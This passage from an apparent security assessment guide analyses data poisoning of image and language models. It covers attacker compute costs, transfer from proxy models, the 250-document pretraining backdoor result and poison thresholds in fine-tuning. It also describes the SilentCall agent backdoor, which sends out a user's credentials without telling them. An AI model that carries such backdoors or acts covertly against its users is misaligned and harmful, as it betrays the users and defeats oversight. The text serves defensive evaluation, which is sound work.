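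Each trial is a complete fine-tuning run followed by a test, so the search takes a few hundred times C_trial. An attacker can reduce this compute by running the early trials at a small scale, because a predictor trained on small runs also helps to rank sets for full-scale fine-tuning. In pretraining, even a small model takes many GPU-hours per run, so an attacker could run only a few trials.

### Training a proxy language model

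When an attack on pretraining does use gradients, the proxy can cost far more than the optimisation. A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

C_proxy ≈ 6 · (number of parameters) · (number of training tokens)

The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications. The forward pass performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations because it computes gradients for both the weights and the signals between layers.

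Bouaziz and colleagues crafted gradient-matched text poisons on proxies of up to 1.4 billion parameters, pretrained on 20 billion tokens. By the formula, pretraining the largest took 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They state that the 1.4-billion-parameter models trained for 128 GPU-hours on the A100, an older data-centre chip. That time fits the victim models, which trained on 10 billion tokens, but training the proxy in that time would require each chip to exceed its maximum speed. At the speed of the victim models' training, the proxy would have taken about 260 GPU-hours.

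The table applies that speed to larger models. The middle row is the largest model in the biggest published study of pretraining poisoning. The last row illustrates frontier scale, with the same 20 training tokens per parameter as the middle row.

| Proxy | Training tokens | Computation | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 20 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 260 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 2.0 × 10²² FLOP | 31,000 |
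| 1 trillion parameters | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 180 million |

At an assumed price of $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, the smallest proxy costs a few hundred dollars, the middle one tens of thousands and the largest hundreds of millions. When the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, cost grows with the square of model size, so a proxy ten times larger costs a hundred times more. A real frontier run could differ from the last row by a factor of several, because developers choose other ratios of tokens to parameters and some models use only part of their weights for each token, so only those weights count toward the compute.

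Optimising the poisons takes little compute compared with training the proxy. In the main comparison by Bouaziz and colleagues, the poisons for all four secrets totalled about 66,000 tokens. If crafting took 200 steps, as in the set-up they detail, the proxy processed about 13 million tokens. The stated batch size might mean that each step averaged 64 noisy versions of every poison, which would bring the total to 840 million. Allowing for second derivatives, crafting with a 1.4-billion-parameter proxy would take between half a GPU-hour and about 30 GPU-hours, or between a fraction of a percent and about an eighth of the compute used to train the proxy.

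To use the method of Bouaziz and colleagues, an attacker must train a language model before making the poisons, unless a suitable one has already been published. They list the compute for this training among the method's limitations.

### How open weights change the bill

An attacker who can download a suitable model reduces C_proxy to nearly zero. In the example above, this would cut the compute needed for the text poisons from at least 260 GPU-hours to at most 30. Downloading a model helps most when the victim fine-tunes the same public model. Against a privately pretrained model, it helps only if the poisons transfer to that model.

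Open weights can also reduce the compute needed for trial runs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how the arrangement of poisons during pretraining affects a backdoor. To avoid the compute required for full pretraining runs, they used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also released the training code, intermediate versions of the weights and the internal state of the training program.

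One experiment resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, after 71,000 batches, and continued for a few hundred steps with poisons in the data. Three hundred steps is about 0.2% of the model's full training. An attacker could do the same, but a short run doesn't show whether the effect would survive the rest of training. Most open models are also released without intermediate versions, which a method such as MetaPoison needs for its proxies at different stages of training.

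An attacker who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and a full gradient takes up another 2 terabytes. Gradient matching on such a model would need dozens of data-centre GPUs at once, even if the job took only a few hours.

### The attacker's bill and the researcher's

Most of the compute reported in a paper is used to measure an attack. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested eight combinations of model size and dataset size, each with three different numbers of poisons, and trained every configuration with three random seeds. The total is about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula, or 380,000 A100 GPU-hours at the speed used above. The nine runs of the 13-billion-parameter model account for over 70% of it.

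The attack used 250 documents, which a simple program can assemble from existing text and random tokens. It involved no proxy model and no optimisation, so the attacker needs almost no compute. The researchers needed 72 models to test whether the required number of documents grows with the size of the model and its dataset, but an attacker can use the published result without repeating the experiment.

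A cautious attacker might still want one trial run. Training the smallest model in the study on its 12 billion tokens would take about 66 A100 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100. Running 300 such trials to search for the best set of poisons would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, so trial-and-error search is practical for fine-tuning but not for pretraining.

When an attack requires computation, the gap between the compute used in the study and the compute needed for the attack is narrower but still large. Bouaziz and colleagues used a total of 2,000 GPU-hours, nearly eight times the estimated compute for their largest proxy. In a typical CIFAR-10 experiment, Geiping and colleagues tested ten attacks and trained eight victims for each. Training the victims took 3,200 epochs, compared with 400 to 600 for crafting all ten attacks.

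## Checking how close the proxy must be to the victim model

A proxy that saves compute is of little use if the poisons made on it don't work on the victim model. When the victim trains from scratch, at least its starting weights will differ from the proxy's. The attacker may also be wrong about the architecture, the random cropping of images, or the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). In experiments, some of these mismatches hardly affect the attack, while others make it fail.

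### Why poisons can transfer at all

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a mathematical account that covers both evasion and poisoning. Suppose the attacker may move a poison's features by a total distance of at most ε. Let v be the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to those features, computed for the victim model, and let u be the same gradient computed for the proxy. An attacker with white-box access to the victim model would move the poison along v and gain about ε‖v‖. An attacker who has only the proxy moves it along u instead, and gains about

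ε ‖v‖ cos(u, v)

The cosine of the angle between the proxy's gradient and the victim's gradient is the fraction of the possible gain that the attacker keeps when the attack is transferred to the victim. The attacker keeps half the gain if the gradients are 60 degrees apart and none if they are at right angles.

This cosine compares two models on the same poison, whereas the one in gradient matching compares the gradients of two samples, a poison and the target, on a single model.

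The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify: the victim model's sensitivity, ‖v‖, and the alignment between the two models' gradients. The attacker's choice of proxy cannot change ‖v‖, which tends to be smaller in a strongly regularised model, meaning one whose training penalises complexity. The third factor is how much the proxy's loss at a given point would change if the attacker retrained the proxy on a fresh sample of similar data. If it would change a lot, the attacker may have found a weakness that only this proxy has. On this account, a simpler proxy is often better than a complex one because its loss is more stable. Averaging over many proxies, as MetaPoison does, also addresses this problem.

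The account assumes that the objective is roughly linear over the distance the poison moves. It also measures a gradual increase in loss, whereas a targeted attack either changes the target's label or fails. An attack that produces half as much gain on the victim model as on the proxy might therefore never succeed. An attacker also can't compute the cosine between the two models' gradients, because that requires the victim model's gradient. In practice, researchers measure transfer by training victim models and counting successes.

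### How the older attacks did under common conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran four attacks on CIFAR-10 in roughly the conditions their designers had used. Two of them, feature collision and convex polytope, were targeted attacks on a single image. Convex polytope surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons. The other two were backdoor attacks that their designers described as clean-label. The researchers ran each attack 100 times, with success rates ranging from 69% to 92%, and then changed the conditions one at a time.

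- **Training recipe.** The designers of the two single-image attacks had tested them only on networks pretrained with an optimizer called Adam. When the victim used stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for image networks, and randomly cropped and flipped its images, feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and convex polytope from 88% to 19%.
- **Victim architecture.** One of the backdoors fell from 69% to 18% when the victim was a ResNet-18 instead of a variant of AlexNet, an older network that few developers still used.
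- **Mismatched architectures.** When the victim's architecture differed from the proxy's, both single-image attacks and the same backdoor succeeded less than 20% of the time.
- **Target image.** Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the researchers mirrored the target photograph. An attacker who wants a physical object misclassified can't know exactly how it will look to the camera, so this is a serious weakness even if the proxy is perfect.

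The original tests had also reused data, which made the attacks look more effective. In three of the four, the victim fine-tuned on images already used to pretrain the network. For feature collision, this in effect let the attacker alter the training set for only the last few epochs.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that tested attacks under the same rules. Poisons could change each pixel by at most 8 levels, and the targets and classes were chosen at random. In the fine-tuning test, the victim took a network pretrained on one dataset, froze it, and trained a final layer on 2,500 images from another, 25 of them poisons. In the other test, the victim trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons. The attacker always used a ResNet-18 as the proxy. The table gives attack success rates.

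| Attack | Frozen network, same as the proxy | Frozen network, different architecture | Trained from scratch, average of three architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

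Results for Bullseye polytope, a later attack related to convex polytope, show that an attack on a frozen network can depend heavily on having that exact network. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, it succeeded every time with the victim's own network as the proxy and 10.5% of the time without it.

In the from-scratch test on CIFAR-10, every attack except gradient matching almost always failed. The TinyImageNet results were less clear. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%, but with 25 trials that is a difference of only three successes, and the victim had the same architecture as the proxy.

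### Gradient matching on other architectures

The 26% in the table is an average over three victim architectures. Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the same benchmark, got an average of 29.67%, and published the result for each architecture. They also tried several proxies at once.

| Proxies used for crafting | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
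| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

With 100 trials per figure, the difference between 45% and 36% could be chance, but the fall to 8% is too large to be chance. It is possibly because ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 have shortcut connections, which carry a signal past some layers, and VGG11 has none. All three are convolutional image networks, so knowing the general family of the victim's architecture may not be enough.

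Extra proxies of the same architecture helped only against victims with that architecture. The mixed set of six proxies raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%, and Geiping and colleagues conclude that an attacker can easily get around the problem. But two of the six were VGG11s, so the result shows that an attacker can prepare for several architectures at once by using more proxies, not that the poisons would work on an architecture missing from the set.

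Geiping and colleagues also tested a victim model whose architecture they didn't know. They uploaded about 950,000 ImageNet photographs, 0.1% of them poisoned, to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing how. They made the poisons with a ResNet-18 proxy, aiming to have the model label one photograph of an otter as a Labrador retriever. In all five training runs, "Labrador retriever" was among the model's top five predictions out of 1,000 classes, but it was the top prediction only once.

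The poisons clearly had an effect, but one success in five is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 0.5% to 72% for this single target. The attacker also had to change pixels by up to 32 levels, compared with 8 or 16 in the other ImageNet experiments. Larger changes should help poisons transfer because they make a poison more like a copy of the target, which would work on any architecture.

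### Mismatches that an attacker can work around

A poisoning attack can still work when the victim trains with random crops and flips, if the attacker plans for them. These augmentations made gradient matching less successful, but it recovered most of the loss when Geiping and colleagues crafted the poisons with the same kinds of crops and flips. The attacker needed to know only the type of augmentation, not the random choices in the victim's run.

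Other parts of the training recipe can matter. For example, the metagradient attack was less effective when the victim didn't use the attacker's smoothed recipe.

Knowing the victim's exact training set seems less important, at least when the attacker has data from the same source. In a small ImageNet test, Geiping and colleagues trained the proxy on a random half of the data and the victim on another random half, so the victim also lost about half the poisons. Four of five attacks still succeeded. When the proxy and victim were each missing 70% of the data, three of five succeeded. Five runs are too few to measure the drop in success rate precisely, but they show that the attack can still work.

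The proxy need not be fully trained. When poisons could change pixels by up to 16 levels, a CIFAR-10 proxy trained for only 20 epochs could be good enough. With a limit of 8 levels, longer training made the proxy more useful.

### Easy and hard targets

Even a nearly perfect proxy doesn't give an attacker the same chance of success against every target. Xu and colleagues tested this with gradient matching on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes. They tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes, poisoning 1% of the data and training eight victim models per attack.

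The average success rate was 79%, but results varied widely between cases. In 59% of the 900 cases the attack worked on all eight victim models, while in 17% it worked on three or fewer. An attacker who can choose among many targets could therefore do much better than the average, and one who needs a particular image misclassified might do much worse.

Xu and colleagues looked for a way to identify hard targets without attacking them. They trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs each and scored each test image by how often the models labelled it correctly across all epochs. Among aeroplane images, attacks succeeded 47% of the time against the 50 with the highest scores and 94% of the time against the 50 with the lowest. With VGG-13, another image network, attacks succeeded 9% or 22% of the time against the highest-scoring images, depending on which wrong label the attacker wanted, and 100%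 of the time against the lowest-scoring ones.

The score separates the extremes well but is a poor predictor for a typical image. Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with the success rate of gradient matching was only −0.14, and on TinyImageNet it did not consistently predict difficulty. A developer could use it to find images that deserve extra protection, but shouldn't treat a middling score as evidence that an image is safe.

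Some of the easiest targets need no attack because the clean model already gives them the attacker's label. In a comparison of different wrong labels, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label for this reason. Without this check, a study would overcount successful attacks.

### Transfer between language models

Bouaziz and colleagues tested how well poison text made by gradient matching on a proxy model transfers to a victim model. The attack plants a secret response, here a single token, to a secret prompt. They tried four secrets with every combination of proxy and victim size, using models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They report that the poisons transfer well and that those made on larger proxies work better on smaller victims.

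For the smallest victim, the p-value was 8 × 10⁻⁴ with a proxy of the same size, 2 × 10⁻⁷ with the middle-sized proxy and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ with the largest. The test checks whether a secret token is among the model's ten most likely tokens, which has a probability of p = 10/49,136 for a random token. The probabilities of this happening for at least one, two or three of four random tokens are about 4p, 6p² and 4p³, which match the three p-values. The smallest proxy therefore got one of the four secret tokens into the top ten, the middle-sized one got two and the largest got three, so each large drop in the p-value reflects only one more token.

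That is good evidence that poisons can transfer between model sizes, but weak evidence that larger proxies work better. The smallest proxy was also trained on more data, 100 billion tokens compared with 20 billion for the others. If larger proxies do work better, that conflicts with the idea that simpler proxies are best, although Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only among models trained with the same learning algorithm.

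The proxies differed from the victims in size and starting weights but were otherwise close, sharing a tokenizer, an architecture family and sources of training text. Bouaziz and colleagues write that crafting the poison required a clean model trained in a similar setting to the victim's. They did not test another tokenizer, and they warn that if the poison does not transfer between tokenizers, an attacker would need one identical to the victim's.

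The influence scores that Luo and colleagues computed for refusals of unanswerable questions offer indirect evidence about more distant models. The researchers ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples separately for each of four open models and compared the top and bottom 1,600. Two OLMo2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, shared 41.5% of the top examples and 49.5% of the bottom ones, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. When the researchers used the smaller OLMo2 model's ranking to choose which answers to rewrite for the other three models, the effect was generally still larger than when they chose answers at random.

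A small proxy can therefore help an attacker decide which examples to change, even for a victim from another family. But the match is far from complete, and the same example may have opposite estimated effects on two models. Between 12.5% and 15.2% of the examples at the bottom of the list for a fourth model, Gemma3-4B, were at the top of the lists for the others. The rewritten answers also didn't depend on matching one model's gradients, because they openly demonstrated the behaviour. Poisons that hide the behaviour would probably be more sensitive to the choice of proxy.

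### Where an attacker can get a close proxy

The closest proxies are public networks that victims download and freeze. An attacker who knows which network the victim uses can hope for success rates like those of bullseye polytope with a matching proxy, but an attacker who guesses wrong loses most of that success. If the victim uses a frozen public network, the assessor should ask whether an outsider could learn or guess which one, for instance because the developer has published its name or because most products of that type use the same one.

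If the victim fine-tunes an open-weight model, a proxy with the same starting weights matches it exactly at first, then less closely as training changes the victim's weights. The size of the gap depends on the length of training, the step size and the other training data, which the attacker may not know. Feature collision became much weaker when the victim trained every layer, even though the attacker had the starting weights. A short fine-tuning run that changes the model only slightly is therefore more exposed than a long one that changes it greatly.

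Subliminal learning is unusual because the effect seems to require a shared starting point. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes them, a "teacher" model is prompted to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then writes something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. A "student" model fine-tuned on only these numbers sometimes picks up the teacher's love of cats. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

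A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the student has the base model's weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small amount Δ, which produces the trait. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs on some unrelated input change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this movement with Δ is

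η ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different too, and the result no longer holds. The argument is only a guide to the cat experiment, where a prompt rather than a change of weights gave the teacher its trait.

This attack needs no gradients, and the attacker may not need the model's weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. An attacker who can query the same closed model that the victim fine-tunes could use it as the teacher. But the students trained only on the teacher's output, so these experiments don't show that a few such samples in a larger dataset would have any effect. The 2026 paper's title also attributes the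 phenomenon to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, the attack would depend on the victim's fine-tuning method as well as on the base model.

Closed models trained from scratch are the hardest to imitate. Bouaziz and colleagues argue that an attacker may still know enough, because closed developers almost certainly use the same Transformer architecture with minimal changes, and some publish their tokenizers. But the data mixture, the training recipe and the details of the architecture stay secret, and the largest victim in their tests had 1.4 billion parameters. The VGG11 result also suggests that sharing a general design may not be enough. Poisons that need a close proxy are therefore an unproven threat to such models, though hand-made poisons don't need a proxy at all.

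### What to demand of a paper that claims transfer

An assessor can accept a claim of transfer for a particular pipeline if the paper's tests include the mismatches that a real attacker on that pipeline would face. The paper should provide:

- **A list of what differed between the proxy and the victim model.** New starting weights alone are a much easier test than a new architecture, tokenizer or recipe. Ideally, the researchers vary these one at a time and then together.
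- **A separate result for each victim.** An average of 30% can hide an 8%.
- **At least one victim architecture that was not among the proxies.** Otherwise the test measures how well the attacker prepared for known victims.
- **A victim who trains normally.** The optimizer, augmentation and length of training should be those a developer would choose, including any that hurt the attack.
- **Results for the same targets without poison.** Only the increase over this baseline is due to the attack.
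- **Randomly chosen targets, with the spread of success rates.** If the attacker in question needs one specific target, the results for hard targets are more relevant than the average.
- **Success as the attacker would define it.** A higher loss, a place among the top five answers or a tiny p-value can show that poisons had an effect without showing that they would change what the model does.
- **Enough trials.** With 100 independent trials, the margin of error is up to 10 percentage points either way. With five, it's too wide to be of much use.

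## Estimating how many poisoned samples are needed

Some attacks must poison a fixed share of the training data, and others a fixed number of samples. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so only the attacks that need a fixed share get harder as models grow.

Suppose a language model is trained on 260 billion tokens. If an attack needs 0.1% of the data, as pretraining researchers had often assumed, the attacker must supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If it needs 250 such documents, the attacker must supply 420,000 tokens, less than 1/600 as much. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of data.

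| Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 20 trillion | 12 million | 0.000002% |

The last row is only arithmetic, because the largest published test of a fixed number stops at 260 billion tokens.

### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models to find out which rule holds. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data.

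The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other behaviours show up only after fine-tuning. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

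With 100 poisoned samples, the attack failed on every model. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Curves in a summary by the AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show that 250 poisoned samples raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. If clean data had diluted the poison, the largest models should have been the least affected.

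The timing of the backdoor is further evidence that the attack needs a fixed number of poisons. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the backdoor appeared after nearly the same number of poisons whether the total was 250 or 500, even though the models given 500 had processed only about half as much clean data by then. Perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisons, so fewer than 250 would probably have been enough for these models. The researchers tested no totals between 100 and 250.

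Model size and clean data mostly grew together, which is a weakness of the design. Larger models learn more from each sample, which could have offset some of the dilution by clean data. Only the runs with half and double the data vary the amount of clean data at a fixed model size, and they cover a fourfold range on the two smallest models. A small model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter is well outside that range.

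### How the poisons arrive

In their resumed Pythia runs, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. For a given number of poisoned samples seen, attack success was similar across this fiftyfold range.

The model did need more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor when they made up as much as half of a batch. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, so putting many poisoned samples into one update wastes some of them.

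In an extreme version, they trained on batches of 1,024 samples that were all poisoned. The attack needed about four of these batches, or some 4,000 samples, and this number again did not depend on whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean data. It was about 16 times the 250 in the main experiment, though the low learning rate (step size) in this test may account for part of the gap. An attacker whose documents end up scattered through a web corpus gets the more efficient arrangement, which takes fewer poisoned samples, without having to control the order of the training data.

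When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps after the last poisoned sample, the backdoor slowly weakened. Its success rate started near 100% for every poison mixture but fell at different rates. This decay could limit how far the fixed-number rule extends. In the 13-billion-parameter runs, the 250 poisoned samples were about a billion tokens apart on average. In a run of 20 trillion tokens, they would be 80 billion apart, and if the backdoor weakened enough between one sample and the next, the attacker would need more of them.

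### The same test in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is cheap enough to test over a much wider range of clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the number of poisons required. They fitted a formula to the results, with s for the success rate, n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisons:

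s = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

For 80% success, this gives about 30 poisons in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The required number grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. The formula for the Pythia experiments does not depend on n. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit equally well and that small changes in the data could produce a different one, so the formula is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

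They repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The learning rate affected the number needed more than the hundredfold change in dataset size did. With 1,000 samples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90.

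All of these backdoors are simple. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more data, and that they haven't tested whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides some evidence that harder behaviours are different. When poisons made up 0.01% or less of the pretraining data, its backdoors in AI agents fired on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training.

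### A harder behaviour with a higher threshold

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter agent that runs shell commands. When the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year, the agent does what the user asked but also sends the user's credentials to an attacker, without mentioning this in its reply. In the paper's threat model, the attacker trains and publishes the model. But the experiments on the number of poisoned samples used ordinary fine-tuning and changed only the data, so they are also relevant to data poisoning.

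The researchers made 161 runs with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed it, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Runs commonly installed it once they had about 1,000.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisons matters and their share doesn't. The floor at 750 is good evidence that a high share isn't enough, but it's less clear that a low share wouldn't hinder the attack. They point out that the backdoor installed less often at shares of 35–45% than at 25–35%, but that dip disappears when the same runs are grouped more broadly.

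| Poisoned share of the data | Runs | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 18 | 0% |
| 15–35% | 77 | 31% |
| 35–55% | 42 | 43% |
| Over 55% | 24 | 88% |

Success rises with the share of poisoned samples here, but runs with more poisons also tended to have higher shares, so this would happen whether success depended on the number or the share. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and every run with a share below 15% had fewer than 750 poisons, so the experiment can't show whether 1,000 poisons would be enough among 100,000 clean conversations. Souly and colleagues tested that kind of dilution, but only with simpler behaviours.

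An attacker who exceeds the threshold has a good chance of success but no guarantee, because results also vary with the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisons and 2,386 clean conversations, differing only in their seed, ended with success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed which runs had installed the backdoor.

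The one clear effect of the clean conversations was to keep the backdoor hidden. In runs where poisons didn't outnumber clean samples, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Where poisons did outnumber clean samples, only 7 of 27 were that selective. An attacker who supplies too many poisons may therefore get a model that misbehaves even without the trigger.

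### Why the number varies

A much easier task needs far fewer poisoned samples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to label prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The backdoor only had to change a one-word answer. With 546 clean samples, 10 poisoned samples had almost no effect, 20 gave an average success rate of 73% and 25 gave 100%.

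For a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the success rate reached 58% with 5 poisons and leveled off by 15. Lelle kept the clean data fixed, so these results don't separate the effect of the number of poisons from that of their share of the data, but they are consistent with larger models needing fewer poisons. Success with 25 poisons fell to 53% when LoRA added half as many weights, and to 79% with a different trigger.

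A complicated trigger can raise the number of poisoned samples needed by orders of magnitude. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tests triggers made of up to ten separate strings, all of which must appear in the input. Even with 10,000 samples, some training runs missed the target error rate when the trigger had nine strings, and most missed it when the trigger had ten.

### When clean data helps the attacker

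Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a backdoor stronger, whereas the fixed-number rule implies that it makes little difference. In one test of subliminal learning, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model instructed to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing a particular user name. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 written for other users, without the German instruction, answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name and never otherwise.

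Extra training time doesn't explain this, because training on the poisons alone for as many steps produced no German. The effect also occurs without a teacher model. To poison a digit classifier, the researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the same digits without the patch, the share of other digits that the patch caused the classifier to read as a 7 rose from 10% to 61%.

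Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on poisons can't tell whether the trait goes with the task or with the trigger, because the two always occur together. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task. They express this in a simple regression model, where L is the fraction of the trait that shows up when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p is the number of poisons, n_c is the number of clean samples, and q measures how closely the clean samples resemble the poisons, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, expressed as equivalent numbers of samples that lack the trait. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisons, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean samples. If the clean data is unrelated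 (q = 0), L stays at 3%. With only 500 poisons, L can't exceed 25%, however much clean data there is.

The experiments roughly followed this pattern. With 100,000 clean lists, the German trait appeared at about 500 poisons and above, and replacing the clean lists with general instructions removed it. But the equation leaves out dilution. When batches contained less than one poison on average, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. Poisons in web-scale pretraining are usually sparser than that, so clean data strengthening a backdoor is mainly a concern for fine-tuning. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could find no backdoor, then create one by mixing in similar clean data.

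In other cases, clean data weakens the attack. Clarke and colleagues cite an attack on preference data that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. They also cite a subliminal-learning experiment in which the effect almost vanished once a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

Theory can support either rule, depending on its assumptions. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues analyse backdoors in linear models and show that strengthening the trigger in the training data helps the attacker only up to a point. In their model, resistance to the trigger grows with the size of the dataset. When the poisoned share is small, their formula for the squared loss implies that the response to a trigger of the best strength is proportional to the square root of that share, so adding clean data weakens the attack. In the regression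 model of Clarke and colleagues, resistance to the trigger equals a fixed number of samples, so the number of poisoned samples limits the attack. A rare trigger in a language model may be closer to the second case, because clean text that never contains the trigger does not directly train the model to stop responding to it.

### Untargeted damage

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general needs poisoned samples that change its predictions on ordinary inputs, rather than only on inputs with a rare trigger. The clean data contains many correct examples of ordinary inputs.

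Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this by pretraining pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of the data was corrupted. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly follows a power law in the poisoned share ε:

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

If an attacker supplies a fixed number of poisoned tokens, a tenfold increase in clean data cuts their share of the training data to about a tenth of what it was. If damage is proportional to that share raised to the power a, it falls about tenfold when a = 1 and about a hundredfold when a = 2.

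The simplest theory predicts a = 2. A small poisoned share moves the best-fitting weights by a distance proportional to ε. The loss on clean data is lowest at the original weights, where its slope is zero, so it rises with the square of that distance. In the experiments, the exponent wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues explain this with a theory that relies on unproven assumptions about how language models train. They also say that very small shares need further experiments, so the power law shouldn't be used to predict the effect of a few hundred documents.

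Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, aims to cause this kind of damage. According to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), it gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' web crawlers to code containing logic errors and other bugs. The organisers, who reportedly work for major US AI companies, promise a "practically endless stream" of such data. Landymore reports no measured effect on any model and leaves open how many sites will take part and whether developers can easily filter out the code.

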